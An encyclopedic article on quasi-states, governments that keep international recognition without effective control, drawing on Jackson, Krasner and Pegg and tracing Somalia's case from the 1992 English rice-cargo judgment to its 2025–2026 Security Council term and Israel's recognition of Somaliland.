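# Quasi-states: governments that keep international recognition after losing effective control

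## Recognition, effective control and the idea of a quasi-state

A quasi-state is a country that other states accept as sovereign although its government has little capacity to govern it. It typically has a seat at the United Nations, embassies abroad and officials who can sign treaties and loans in its name, but very little working administration. The political scientist Robert Jackson gave the word this meaning in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (1987). He applied it to former colonies, above all in Africa, which he described as independent "largely by international courtesy". The extreme case is Somalia after 1991, which remained a recognised state with no working government.

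Governments usually have both recognition from other states and effective control at home, but the government of a quasi-state keeps its recognition after losing control. Lawyers, sociologists and students of international relations use different terms for recognition and control, and these terms do not correspond exactly.

### The state and its government

In international law a state is a legal person, much as a company is in domestic law. It can own property, owe money and make treaties, and it remains the same person when the people running it change. A government is its agent. After a coup the country's debts and treaties normally stand because the state that contracted them still exists, although different people now have the authority to borrow and sign treaties for it.

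Other states therefore decide separately whether to recognise a state and whether to recognise its government. *La reconnaissance des nouveaux Etats et des nouveaux gouvernements* (1936), a resolution by the Institut de Droit international, an association of international lawyers, defines both. To recognise a state is to declare that an organised and independent political society exists on a particular territory and can observe international law, and to treat it as a member of the international community. To recognise a government is to declare that a person or group is in a position to bind the state they claim to represent, and to show willingness to deal with them. The Foreign Office's *Case on Behalf of the Foreign Secretary* (2021), a brief in a British lawsuit, uses a shorter version from the lawyer James Crawford, in which recognising a state is a question of "international existence"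 and recognising a government is a question of "international representation".

In that lawsuit, two rival boards each claimed the right to give instructions for Venezuela's central bank. Nicolás Maduro's government backed one, and Juan Guaidó, whom Britain had recognised as interim president in February 2019, had appointed the other. The UK Supreme Court noted in *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) that Venezuela's continued existence as a state was not in question. The dispute was about who could speak for it. Maduro's officials meanwhile kept running the country, and British diplomats kept dealing with some of them when they had to. The Foreign Office insisted that these dealings did not amount to recognition.

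### What makes a state

The usual legal starting point is the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, which states in the Americas signed in 1933. Under Article 1, a state should have a government, a defined territory, a permanent population and the ability to conduct relations with other states. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition. Lawyers call this the declaratory view, in which recognition acknowledges that a state already exists. In the rival constitutive view, recognition is part of what makes an entity a state.

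Sociologists tend to start from Max Weber, who defined the state by a means that other associations lack. In the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), he said that the people of a state successfully claim that nobody else may rightfully use force on their territory. The claim has to succeed, so if a rebel army drives the government out of a province and keeps order there, the government has stopped being a state in that province under this definition, and the rebels have a fair claim to have become one.

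The Montevideo list is much less demanding, since it requires a government but doesn't specify how much it must govern. In practice, states have filled this gap with the idea of effective control. Herbert Morrison, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the House of Commons in 1951 that a new regime counted as the de facto government once it had effective control over most of the state's territory and seemed likely to keep it. *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (Jackson and Rosberg, 1982) defines control more exactly, as "the ability to pronounce, implement, and enforce commands, laws, policies, and regulations". This definition includes both making decisions and getting them obeyed, and a government can lose either ability while keeping the other.

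### Empirical and juridical statehood

Jackson and Carl Rosberg asked why weak African states had survived. At various times since independence, the governments of Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Sudan, Uganda and Zaire had lost control of important parts of their countries to rivals. Soldiers had carried out more than 41 successful coups in 22 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 1958 and the summer of 1981. When Katangan forces invaded Zaire's copper-rich Shaba province in 1977 and 1978, the national army could not stop them, and President Mobutu had to call on Morocco, Belgium, France and the United States. By Weber's test, several of these countries were not states for a while. Yet none had disappeared, no neighbour had absorbed one against its government's wishes, and no internal war had divided one.

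Jackson and Rosberg distinguished two kinds of statehood. Empirical statehood is a government's actual ability to hold a population together as a political community and to make and enforce decisions over it. Juridical statehood is the legal status of having a recognised territory and recognised independence, which only other states can confer. They illustrated the difference with the Transkei and Lesotho, two small territories in southern Africa. The Transkei was one of the "homelands" that South Africa's apartheid government had set up for its black population. They thought it functioned no worse than some other territories in Africa, but only South Africa recognised it, so it was not a state. Lesotho, which is entirely surrounded by South Africa, had received its independence from Britain and had all the rights of a recognised state.

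Empirical statehood had varied enormously across sub-Saharan Africa, from Kenya or the Ivory Coast at one end to Chad at the other, but juridical statehood and survival had both stayed constant. Jackson and Rosberg therefore argued that legal status, and other states' support for it, must explain most of that survival. They considered the objection that the states survived only because their neighbours were too weak to conquer them, and in reply pointed to Uganda, where Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in 1979. Uganda's borders and legal identity remained intact after the invasion.

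Since 1982, Eritrea has left Ethiopia (in 1993) and South Sudan has left Sudan (in 2011), both after decades of war. But the government losing the territory agreed to each separation. Jackson and Rosberg's forecast has held up fairly well, because they predicted only that borders were unlikely to change without such consent.

They also warn against confusing legitimacy among other states with legitimacy among a government's own citizens. Amin's government had the first but not the second in its last years, and they consider the early Soviet government an example of the reverse. Only legitimacy among states affects juridical statehood.

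### Negative and positive sovereignty

In the 1987 article, Jackson recast the same contrast as one between two kinds of sovereignty. Negative sovereignty is a right against outsiders, here a former colony's right to independence. Positive sovereignty is the internal capacity for effective and civil government. A quasi-state has negative sovereignty but little positive sovereignty. Jackson argued more broadly that decolonisation had left the world with two coexisting standards of statehood, an older empirical one and a newer juridical one, and that the rules now arguably favoured the weak for the first time in modern international history.

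Positive sovereignty comes in degrees, since a government can always be a little better or worse at collecting taxes, whereas negative sovereignty is an entitlement that a country either has or lacks. Jackson quotes Crawford's remark that a state is a fact in the way a treaty is, not in the way a chair is, because it is a status that rules attach to a situation. Other states can grant that status quickly, but they cannot grant a civil service. Jackson (1990), in *States and Quasi-States*, the first chapter of a book on sovereignty and the Third World, accordingly observes that international society can enfranchise states easily but has great difficulty in empowering them. The same chapter describes how weakness, which once endangered a country's independence, became a ground for claiming assistance after 1945.

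Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, divides the idea more finely, into four things that people call sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border, including goods, money, people and disease. Domestic sovereignty refers to the authority structures inside a country and how effectively they regulate what people do. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the exclusion of outside authority from those structures. International legal sovereignty is mutual recognition between states. Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". The examples in the table are Krasner's, and the Taiwan example comes from a later article, Krasner (2013), *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again*.

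| Case | Present | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Zaire/Congo in the 1990s | International legal sovereignty | Domestic sovereignty |
| Somalia in the late 1990s | Vattelian sovereignty, so long as no outsider tried to shape its institutions | Interdependence sovereignty |
| Eastern European states during the Cold War | International legal sovereignty | Vattelian sovereignty |
| Members of the European Union | International legal sovereignty | Some Vattelian sovereignty, which they gave up by treaty |
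| Taiwan | Effective government at home | Recognition by most states |

Jackson's negative sovereignty combines two items that Krasner's list keeps separate, recognition and freedom from interference. This matters little for most of Jackson's African cases, because those countries had both. It matters more for eastern Europe under Soviet domination, where governments had full recognition but an outside power had penetrated their institutions. Krasner estimated in 2013 that between a quarter and a third of generally recognised states had a similar mismatch, lacking either effective domestic sovereignty or autonomy from outside authority. The estimate is rough, and it groups the prosperous members of the European Union with collapsed states.

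### One word with two opposite meanings

Jackson uses "quasi-state" for a recognized state whose ability to govern is doubtful. Some scholars of the breakaway regions of the former Soviet Union use it in the opposite sense, for territories that govern themselves without recognition. Pål Kolstø, for instance, wrote in 2006 of "unrecognized quasi-states".

In his doctoral thesis, *On the margins* (1997), Scott Pegg calls unrecognised entities that govern territory de facto states, and describes the type as "almost the inverse" of Jackson's quasi-state. A quasi-state has a flag, ambassadors and a seat at the United Nations, but its government often has no control beyond the capital, and may not control even that. A de facto state controls a territory, provides services to the people in it and has some popular support in return, but other states refuse to recognise it. Pegg's four case studies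 were Eritrea before its independence, the parts of Sri Lanka that the Tamil Tigers then held, Somaliland and Northern Cyprus. In his 1998 book, *International Society and the De Facto State*, Pegg stresses that a quasi-state remains legitimate however ineffective it is; a de facto state does not gain the same standing by being effective.

There is good reason to keep both terms as Pegg uses them. Jackson's use of "quasi-state" for a recognised state that lacks effective control is the older of the term's two uses, and "de facto state" clearly describes an entity that has effective control but lacks recognition.

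### A European yardstick

Critics of Jackson's vocabulary object that calling a country a "quasi" state treats it as a defective copy of a European original that is largely imaginary.

The work of people who use the concepts supports this. Jackson and Rosberg admit that the lawyers' idea of "effective government", with its central legislature and administration, is somewhat Eurocentric, since many African rulers governed by decree. Krasner denies that sovereignty ever had a golden age. In the nineteenth century, committees of foreign bondholders regulated financial affairs in some Balkan states. After the First World War, as Krasner recounts in the later article, the major powers made recognition and membership of the League of Nations conditional on protection for minorities in more than 25 new states. Many European governments would therefore have failed the test that the word "quasi" seems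 to imply.

Carolyn Warner made a historical version of the complaint in 1999, criticising Jackson's treatment of nineteenth-century African polities. Asante, in what is now Ghana, had a bureaucracy, a legal system, an army and a diplomatic corps. Warner argues that European powers colonised such places for economic gain, and that the supposed weakness of African government had little to do with it. The historian A. G. Hopkins partly agrees in *Quasi-states, weak states and the partition of Africa* (2000). He accepts that Jackson underrated these states, and that some of Jackson's remarks on African societies come uncomfortably close to the old dismissal of African history as the doings of barbarous tribes.

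But Hopkins thinks that Warner's criticism misses the concept. Jackson reserved "quasi-state" for countries that came into being after 1945 under rules that shield them from outside attack. Weak states have existed throughout history, but earlier ones had to defend themselves. The Asante state had begun to lose control of its outlying provinces in the 1820s, and no rule of the time protected it when British troops entered its capital in 1896. An equally weak member of the United Nations would today very probably keep its legal status as a state. The difference lies in the rules, and one can describe it without judging how well Africans governed themselves.

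Jackson and Rosberg's answer is that Europe is the wrong model for Africa and that this was always their point. *Soberanía y subdesarrollo* (2008), the Spanish translation of their 1986 article, describes how competition between European states forced governments to modernise or risk losing their independence. The number of independent polities fell from about 200 in 1648 to fewer than 50 in 1900. African colonies never went through this process. In the 1930s, fewer than 1,400 colonial officials governed Nigeria's 20 million people.

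These replies support the distinction better than they support the word "quasi", which still sounds judgmental. One can check any country for a gap between legal title and actual control, whether or not Europe ever lived up to the ideal.

### Three ways to hold a title without control

Recognition can outlast effective control in three different conditions. One is the absence of any government, as in Somalia after 1991. Other states went on recognising Somalia, but it existed only as a legal person, with nobody they could accept as its agent.

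More often a government survives but loses territory or leaves the country. When Iraq occupied Kuwait in 1990, the Kuwaiti government went abroad, and the UK Supreme Court recalls that United Nations resolutions obliged Britain to recognise no other regime in its place. A cabinet in exile can still take decisions but cannot get anyone at home to carry them out. Governments that hold the capital but have lost much of the countryside face a milder form of the same problem.

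A different case is a government that stays in place while someone else makes its decisions. The police and the courts obey the ministries, but the ministries pass on choices made elsewhere. Krasner gives the example of Czechoslovakia after 1968, whose policies followed from institutions and personnel that the Soviet Union had imposed. One can call this a nominal government, since it holds office and has recognition but does not make the decisions that matter.

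The boundary between having and losing effective control is not sharp, because every government makes concessions to allies and creditors. A reasonable test is whether the government could decide otherwise and carry out its decision. Members of the European Union pass this test because they gave up certain powers by treaty and can take them back by leaving, as Britain did in 2020. Czechoslovakia's government failed it in 1968, when its leaders began reforms in the spring and Soviet-led troops invaded in August.

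A nominal government is by far the hardest of these conditions to detect from abroad. A lost province shows up on a map and an exiled cabinet has a foreign address, but a nominal government's administration still works, so an observer who asks only whether people obey its orders will conclude that it has effective control. Britain adopted a stricter formula in 1980, when it announced that it would stop formally recognising governments. The foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, said it would consider whether new regimes were able "of themselves" to exercise effective control. On a plain reading, "of themselves" excludes a regime that governs only by another's power. But Carrington was speaking of regimes that come to power unconstitutionally, so the test would not apply to a government that took office lawfully and later let someone else make its decisions.

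## Somalia after 1991: a recognised state without a government

Siad Barre, the general who had ruled Somalia since a coup in 1969, lost power in January 1991 when rebel movements drove him out of the capital, Mogadishu. The rebels agreed on little beyond removing him. Mr Justice Hobhouse, an English High Court judge, wrote in *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey (Suisse) S.A. and Others* (Queen's Bench Division, March 1992) that the central government "ceased to exist". The Somali National Movement held the north-west and tried to set up a separate state there. Another group held the north-east, and three more, one of them made up of Barre's followers, divided the south. The United Somali Congress held Mogadishu and in about February proclaimed Ali Mahdi Mohamed president, on no clear legal basis. The other clans refused to accept him, and the Congress itself soon split between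 him and General Mohamed Farah Aidid.

In July 1991 the president of neighbouring Djibouti chaired a conference to produce a government with wider support. The presidents of Kenya and Uganda attended, along with representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, eleven other governments, the Arab League, the Organisation of African Unity and the European Economic Community. Six Somali groups signed an agreement that revived the 1960 constitution for up to two years, provided for an assembly of 123 members and named Ali Mahdi provisional president. But the Somali National Movement, which held the north-west, had declined to attend, and Aidid, who held half of the capital, seems to have stayed away too, so the agreement did not bind either of them.

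Ali Mahdi appointed Omer Arteh Qalib as prime minister on 6 August, and Qalib appointed ministers. This interim government could not operate in Mogadishu, and Qalib worked from a hotel in Riyadh. In November the two wings of the United Somali Congress began a battle for the capital that killed or injured thousands of people, and neither had won by the following spring.

### The rice cargo

By January 1991, the month Barre fell, the Republic of Somalia had bought a cargo of rice for delivery to Mogadishu. Fighting made it impossible to unload the ship, so its owners asked the High Court in London what to do. Fatuma Isaak Bihi, whom Barre's government had appointed an ambassador to the United Nations, held the bills of lading, which entitle their holder to collect a cargo. The court took custody of the bills so that the rice could be sold, and it held the net proceeds of $2,353,991.95. With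 interest, the fund had grown to about $2.5 million by the end of January 1992.

Half a million dollars was enough to cover anything the shipping companies might claim, and everyone agreed that the other $2 million belonged to the Republic of Somalia. But a state can only receive money through an agent, so the court had to decide who that agent was.

Qalib had written from Riyadh in May 1991, two months before the Djibouti conference, to instruct a firm of London solicitors on behalf of "the Interim Government of the Somali Republic". He confirmed the instructions in January 1992. The solicitors argued that the interim government was the only institution able to take the money and needed it urgently to fight famine. On 7 February, after a hearing of about 20 minutes, another judge ordered the payment of $2 million to the solicitors unless somebody came forward with a reason against it.

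Bihi, who had at first supported Barre's claim to be president and was deeply hostile to Ali Mahdi, came forward but did not ask for the money herself. She argued that Somalia had no government and that the fund should stay where it was until there was one. This was a good argument against the solicitors, but it also left her without standing, because an ambassador speaks for a government and she accepted that the government that had appointed her no longer existed. Britain had never accredited her either. Hobhouse refused to let her join the case, but at her suggestion he invited the Attorney-General to appoint a neutral lawyer to assist the court. That lawyer reached the same conclusion as Bihi.

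Before 1980 an English judge would have asked the Foreign Office whether it recognised the interim government, and the answer would have settled the matter. Lord Carrington's announcement that Britain would stop recognising governments had ended that procedure. Some scholars thought that courts should now infer recognition from the Foreign Office's behaviour. Hobhouse thought this unworkable and decided the question on the evidence, using four factors:

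1. whether the claimant is the constitutional government of the state;
2. how much administrative control it exercises "of itself" over the territory, of what kind, and how stable that control is;
3. whether the British government has dealings with it, and of what nature;
4. in marginal cases, how far other states recognise it as the government.

The interim government was not the constitutional successor to Barre's, because the Djibouti agreement had no basis in Somali constitutional law. To assess control, Hobhouse relied on Lord Atkin's 1939 description of governing as keeping law and order, maintaining courts, and making laws for the inhabitants. The interim government did none of this. The British Foreign Office wrote that it kept up formal contact with all the factions but dealt with none of them "on a government to government basis". In an earlier letter, two weeks after the Djibouti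 conference, it had written that it was "very difficult to judge" who the government of Somalia was.

The solicitors' best remaining argument was the international support for Ali Mahdi. Hobhouse accepted that this was relevant, since conducting foreign relations is part of what a government does. But he held that it was not enough to make a regime with no constitutional title and virtually no control a government. If other states recognised such a regime, they would have to be doing so for policy reasons, because it lacked the legal characteristics of a government. He ordered that the money stay in court.

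The decision settled only who could act for Somalia in an English court, and it bound nobody outside England. Its reasoning also depended on how the interim government had come about. Hobhouse remarked that a constitutional government might keep its status for a time after losing control, but that a new regime has to establish control before it can count as a government. Barre's government might have benefited from the first rule, but even its own ambassador accepted that it no longer existed. Ali Mahdi's interim government had to establish control and could not, so nobody had the authority to receive the Republic's $2 million.

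The interim government had almost no control of any kind, so Hobhouse did not need to ask whether it exercised control "of itself". That phrase matters much more for later Somali governments, which held Mogadishu with the help of foreign armies.

### Somalia's seat at the United Nations

The UN Security Council was less strict than the judge. Seven weeks before Hobhouse ruled that Qalib did not lead a government, the Council treated his letter from the hotel in Riyadh as a request from the state. Security Council Report's *S/23445*, a summary of the letter to the Council, records that Fatun Mohamed Hassan, the chargé d'affaires (acting head) of Somalia's mission in New York, asked on 20 January 1992 for a meeting on the situation in Somalia. She was forwarding a request from Qalib, who had signed as "Prime Minister of Somalia". The Council met three days later. According to the record of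 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 733 (1992)*, it invited "the representative of Somalia" to take part without a vote and acted after "considering the request by Somalia".

Hobhouse had seen these documents and did not think they proved much. Hassan's letter introduced Qalib as someone whom the parties at Djibouti had appointed, an odd way for Hassan to describe his own prime minister. The UN Secretary-General was also ambiguous, reporting in a single sentence that he had sent the resolution to "Interim President Ali Mahdi Mohamed" and to General Aidid. Ali Mahdi got the title but was still one of several parties to a war. The United Nations needed Somali recipients for its letters and could write to them without deciding who governed.

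In early December 1992 the Council authorised a military force under American command without Somali consent, as there was no government to give it. The Permanent Mission of Somalia to the United Nations in New York was still working afterwards. Its *Letter dated 23 December 1992* is another communication from the chargé d'affaires to the president of the Council.

The record for the rest of the decade is much thinner. Under the General Assembly's rules, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister must sign a delegation's credentials, and in Somalia several rivals claimed those offices. The UN General Assembly's *First Report of the Credentials Committee* (2000) lists 132 states that had submitted formal credentials by 1 November 2000, and Somalia is not among them. This is weak evidence by itself, since more than 50 other members were also missing and the committee expected to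 hear about them later. But *Government recognition in Somalia and regional political stability in the Horn of Africa* (2002) describes a new transitional government, formed in 2000, as "re-assuming" the seat, which implies a gap. Most likely, Somalia remained a member throughout, a chargé d'affaires spoke for it at least until the end of 1992, and no government properly occupied the seat again until 2000.

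Somalia's membership itself was safe. In his doctoral thesis, *International Law and State Failure*, Carter (2000) compared Somalia with Yugoslavia, which other states did treat as having ceased to exist. He found a "strong inertia" against concluding that a state has failed, unless that conclusion came with a possible solution. Yugoslavia had one because its republics could become new states, but nobody had a comparable replacement for Somalia as a whole.

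### What stopped and what went on

The collapse reached every part of the administration. *Legality in a Collapsed State* (Osinbajo 1996) lists the regional governments, legislatures, courts, police and prisons among the institutions that disappeared. The United Nations tried to rebuild them. Its operation in Somalia had about 28,000 personnel at its peak and cost $1.5 billion a year. Osinbajo records that by February 1995 it had reopened regional courts in 10 of the country's 18 regions and district courts in 43 of about 105 districts, and was paying the salaries of about 233 judges and court staff. With other agencies, it also set up vegetable farms and clinics in prisons. Yet a Security Council delegation that visited in October 1994 found "a vacuum of civil authority". The United Nations force left in March 1995.

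Some services survived because an outside body could provide them from another country. From 1996 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, managed Somali airspace through a caretaker authority in Nairobi, and charges on airlines crossing the country paid for it. Control returned to Mogadishu at the end of 2017. Much like the court with the rice money, the agency looked after something that belonged to Somalia because Somalia had no agent to do so.

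People went on using the Somali shilling after the central bank collapsed, and faction leaders and traders imported new notes from foreign printers. The notes lost most of their value but remained useful for small purchases. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that about 98 per cent of the shillings in circulation were counterfeit, although "counterfeit" is hard to define when a currency has no legitimate issuer.

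Somali passports, which depended on trust abroad, fared worse. Traders in Mogadishu's main market sold them to anyone who could pay, and the United States and other countries refused to accept them because no competent authority backed them. Somalia's embassy in Washington closed in May 1991, though the United States never formally broke off diplomatic relations. In some other cities, Somali diplomats, including Bihi, stayed at their posts after the government that had sent them collapsed.

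Treaties show most clearly the limits of what outside bodies could do for Somalia. The General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, and within a decade almost every country had joined. For years the only United Nations members outside it were the United States, which chose not to ratify, and Somalia, which had no government able to do so. A Somali transitional government signed the convention in 2002, but Somalia did not ratify it until 2015. An outside body can direct aircraft or pay a judge, but ratifying a treaty, like giving a receipt for the state's money, requires someone with authority to bind the state.

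Private businesses also managed to operate without a government, up to a point. Coca-Cola signed a franchise agreement in 2004 with a bottling company near Mogadishu that had almost 400 shareholders from all the country's clans. Mogadishu had television stations, but its airport and seaport were unusable. Hendrix (2006), in *Law Without State*, uses the Coca-Cola agreement to ask what would happen if the partners fell out. No national court could have heard the case, and the courts in Mogadishu answered to warlords, clans or local businessmen. A foreign creditor who won a judgment elsewhere would have found no Somali authority to enforce it.

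Hendrix also points out a less obvious problem. International organisations supplied many of the services expected of a central government, and in some fields they functioned as one. But there was no Somali government to hold them to account, so people in Somalia had no say in how these services were run.

### Governments formed at conferences

In 2000 another conference in Djibouti, at Arta, set up a Transitional National Government, which took Somalia's seats at the United Nations and in the regional organisations. A year later, according to the 2002 article, the south was still fragmented, with clans and faction leaders fighting one another. This government did not obviously control more than the one Hobhouse had rejected, but other states had changed their minds about what to accept. The article argues that states use recognition to influence political reality, and that their particular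 interests had made reconciliation in Somalia harder.

The Transitional National Government never took control of the country. In 2004 a Transitional Federal Government, formed by Somali politicians in Kenya, replaced it. By one count there had been 13 earlier attempts to form a government. Hendrix noted that the new government's position was circular, since Somalia belonged to the African Union only because an earlier transitional government that had never taken power had signed up, and the new one was asking the Union to put it into power.

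For its first years the new government could not use the capital and sat in provincial towns. In June 2006 the Islamic Courts, a movement that had grown out of the businessmen's courts, took Mogadishu from the warlords. Ethiopia's army drove the Courts out at the end of the year and brought the government in. African Union troops began to arrive in 2007 to protect it. Al-Shabaab, a militia that came out of the Courts and later joined al-Qaeda, then conquered most of southern Somalia. At its weakest, the government held only a few districts of Mogadishu behind African Union lines, while its ministers continued to represent the whole country abroad.

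Like the former colonies Jackson describes, the transitional governments were recognised before they had control, in the hope that control would follow. Under Hobhouse's test, the Transitional Federal Government would have had difficulty showing that it exercised control "of itself", since Ethiopian and then Ugandan and Burundian soldiers supplied much of the control it had.

The transition formally ended in 2012, when a Federal Government of Somalia took office. The United States recognised it in January 2013, having recognised no Somali government since 1991. In the Heritage Institute's *Somalia's Juridical Sovereignty and the Perils of an Evolving Post–Rules-Based Order*, the Somali researcher Ibrahim Mukhtar acknowledges significant progress since then toward peace and stability, but observes that Somalia has now been divided for longer than it was united. It was united for less than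 31 years, and about 80 per cent of the population was born after that period ended.

### A term on the Security Council

In June 2024 the General Assembly elected Somalia to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026. Ibrahim and Majid (2024), in *Questions of Sovereignty*, contrast this success with the government's position at home, describing Somalia as working largely as a series of city states. The federal authorities occupy a fortified zone in Mogadishu, and regional administrations with limited loyalty to them run other towns. In the south, al-Shabaab arguably held more territory than the government. It also had a good deal of effective control in areas nominally under the government, taxing businesses there and running courts that many people chose to use because they considered them relatively fair and knew the judgments would be enforced.

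Ibrahim and Majid suggest that foreign support for the government's claim to rule may be part of the problem, since ministers who can rely on it have less reason to provide services or negotiate with rivals. This is plausible but hard to prove. The federal government has faced an insurgency for its entire existence, and without foreign support it might have lost.

Somalia held the monthly presidency of the Council for the second time in January 2026. The first time was in January 1972, when its foreign minister was the same Qalib who later wrote to London from the hotel in Riyadh. The Heritage Institute (2026), a Somali research organisation, compared the two terms. In the 1970s Somalia's diplomats drafted and negotiated resolutions and worked under clear instructions from Mogadishu. Their successors had the same powers on the Council but far less support. The mission in New York often relied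 on just a few permanent staff and lacked specialists in international law and sanctions. It could not cover all the informal meetings at which the permanent members settle the wording of resolutions.

The institute also found that the mission received little direction from home. Somalia had had three foreign ministers in four years, after five in five years under the previous president. Clan power-sharing influenced the choice of ambassadors, and some embassies struggled with basic consular work. Diplomats in New York often had to decide Somalia's position themselves during negotiations. These findings rest partly on three interviews, two of them with former foreign ministers who may have held grudges, and the researchers had no access to serving officials in Mogadishu or at the mission. The institute still credits the diplomats with learning the Council's procedures very quickly.

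Somalia's gap between legal recognition and capacity to govern extends to foreign policy, where a quasi-state's government is supposed to be strongest. A vote in the Council counts the same whether a ministry has considered it for a month or a diplomat has decided it that afternoon.

### Somaliland and the borders of 1960

The Somali National Movement declared the north-west independent in May 1991 under the name Somaliland. Somaliland has since been the main test of whether Somalia can keep its title to territory over which it has no control. In the correspondence over the rice cargo, the Foreign Office twice replied to questions about the secession that Britain, the former colonial power, had not recognised it. No member of the United Nations recognised Somaliland for 34 years, although it had a relatively stable administration and Somalia for much of that time had none.

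Somalia and Somaliland both appeal to the African rule that borders at independence should stand. Somalia applies it to the borders of the republic that emerged in 1960. Somaliland replies, as Ibrahim and Majid explain, that it had been a separate British protectorate and was independent for five days in June 1960 before it merged with the former Italian colony to the south. It therefore sees itself as leaving a voluntary union and returning to an earlier border. The rule does not settle the dispute because it does not specify whether the border of June or July 1960 counts.

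Israel recognised Somaliland on 26 December 2025, days before Somalia took the Council presidency. Somaliland opened an embassy in Jerusalem the following June, according to New Vision's *Somaliland opens embassy in Jerusalem* (2026). On 1 November 2026 an Israeli ambassador presented his credentials in Hargeisa, Somaliland's capital, though he was expected to be non-resident at first, according to WardheerNews' *Israel Opens Diplomatic Mission in Somaliland After Historic Recognition* (2026). The African Union, the Arab League and China rejected the recognition, and the United States and the European Union reaffirmed their support for Somalia's territorial integrity.

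Recognition by one state does not transfer territory, and most states still regard Somaliland as part of Somalia. But it may matter more here than it would elsewhere. A government with soldiers and tax collectors in a province can lose a diplomatic argument about it and still control it. The government in Mogadishu has had neither in Hargeisa since 1991, so its claim there depends almost entirely on other states' agreement.

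### What the government held at the end of 2026

Reports from autumn 2026 disagree about how much territory the government controls, and most come from people with a stake in the matter. allAfrica's *Somalia Claims 55 Percent of Al-Shabaab Territory Liberated* (2026) reported that in October Somalia's national security adviser said government forces had freed more than 55 per cent of the territory once held by militants. The claim gives no starting date, and even if it is right, a large part of that territory was still outside the government's control. In the same month President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud said that al-Shabaab was now hundreds of kilometres from Mogadishu. Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab Cannot Take Control of Somalia, Says President* (2026) noted that he did not name the areas he meant.

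The president's description is hard to reconcile with events on the ground. Kaab TV's *Al-Shabaab Moves Into Areas Near Mogadishu After Army Pullback* (2026) reported that in early September soldiers withdrew from positions outside the capital towards one of its districts, and al-Shabaab fighters moved in behind them without much resistance. Officials had not verified the exact positions. On 24 November, *Somali Forces Capture Leego and Jameeco, Destroying Al-Shabaab Bases* (Ali, 2026) reported an army success, but the capture also showed that al-Shabaab had bases in Leego, which is on the road from Mogadishu to Baidoa, well under 200 kilometres from the capital.

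Foreign support was also in doubt. The United States had spent an estimated $3.6 billion on African Union missions in Somalia since 2007, and in July 2026 it announced that it would stop funding the United Nations office that supplies them. allAfrica's *Al-Shabab Remains Stronger Than Ever After Two Decades of Peacekeeping in Somalia* (2026), relaying a *Foreign Policy* report, adds that al-Shabaab had regained significant territory despite this help. The United States later extended its funding for a year. It pays about a quarter of the office's $500 million annual budget, according to Garowe Online's *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?* (2026).

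The government's constitutional position had also weakened. The president's term had ended in May 2026, and politicians were still arguing about elections, constitutional changes and the powers of the regions. *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), allAfrica's republication of a commentary from the Ethiopian magazine *Addis Standard*, argues that such disputes have helped al-Shabaab as much as its military victories have.

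On Hobhouse's first two factors, the federal government has a disputed constitutional mandate and partial control that relies on foreign help. It is still far better placed than the interim government of 1991, because it has ministries in Mogadishu and an army that can take towns. Unlike Qalib, it also has normal dealings with Britain, which has an embassy in Mogadishu and treats it as the government of Somalia. Hobhouse thought evidence of such dealings would be almost impossible to rebut. If the rice money were still in court, a London judge would very probably let this government collect it.

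## Why the law lets a government keep its status after losing control

Somalia remained a state through more than twenty years of collapse and transitional rule. Hobhouse refused to hand the rice money to Qalib, but he accepted that a constitutional government might keep its status for a time after losing control. International lawyers explain the survival of states and of governments by separate rules, and the rule that protects states is much firmer.

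### The presumption that a state continues

In *The Creation of States in International Law* (2006), James Crawford finds a "strong presumption" that a state continues, with its rights and obligations, through revolutions and through periods when it has no effective government or none at all (quoted in Moscoso de la Cuba, *The statehood of 'collapsed' states in Public International Law*, 2011). Military occupation does not end a state either, even if nobody claims to represent the occupied country.

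Evidence can rebut the presumption that a state continues to exist, but it rarely has. Crawford lists only ten states that ceased to exist between 1945 and 2005. Seven merged or split by choice, such as East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The other three did not choose to end. India annexed Hyderabad in 1948, North Vietnam absorbed the South after winning the war, and Yugoslavia broke up. In every case other states took over the territory, and no state is on the list merely because its government collapsed. The list includes Somaliland because it was briefly independent in 1960, so Crawford thought it had once been a state. That supports one step in Somaliland's argument about borders, but not its claim to be a state now.

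Becoming a state used to be much harder than remaining one. Finland declared independence from Russia in 1917, but revolution and foreign armies drove its government from the capital. Lawyers appointed by the League of Nations concluded that Finland had not definitely become a state until its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country "without the assistance of foreign troops". The Congo had far less of a government in 1960. Within months of independence, provinces were trying to secede and the central government had split into two factions, yet the United Nations admitted the country that September without dissent.

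Moscoso de la Cuba attributes the change to the right of colonial peoples to self-determination, and cites a General Assembly resolution under which a lack of preparation should never delay independence. The Assembly adopted it in December 1960, so it confirmed a change already evident in the Congo's admission. The Somali governments that relied on Ethiopian and African Union troops could not have created a state by the standard the League's lawyers used for Finland, but they did not have to, because Somalia was already a state.

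The presumption protects outsiders as well as the state. If Somalia had ceased to exist in 1991, its creditors would have lost their debtor and its neighbours might have treated its land as open to claims. Where a foreign army has removed the government, lawyers also cite the principle that nobody gains a right from a wrong. Other states have sometimes let a conqueror's gains stand anyway, as in Hyderabad and South Vietnam.

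### Incumbents and challengers

Crawford (2019) writes in *Recognition of states and governments* that a state without a recognised government keeps its title to its territory but may need "some form of curatorship". This means that someone else looks after its affairs, as the English court did with the rice money.

The law does not presume that a government lasts forever, but it gives a government that already has legal status a large advantage over anyone trying to replace it. In the chapter *The International Legal Criteria for Governmental Status*, Pavlopoulos (2024) explains that a new regime without a constitutional title must win effective control before it becomes the government, while an incumbent can keep its status without controlling any territory or even being in the country. During the Spanish Civil War, most states kept recognising the Republic while Franco's forces held most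 of Spain. They switched once Franco controlled the country.

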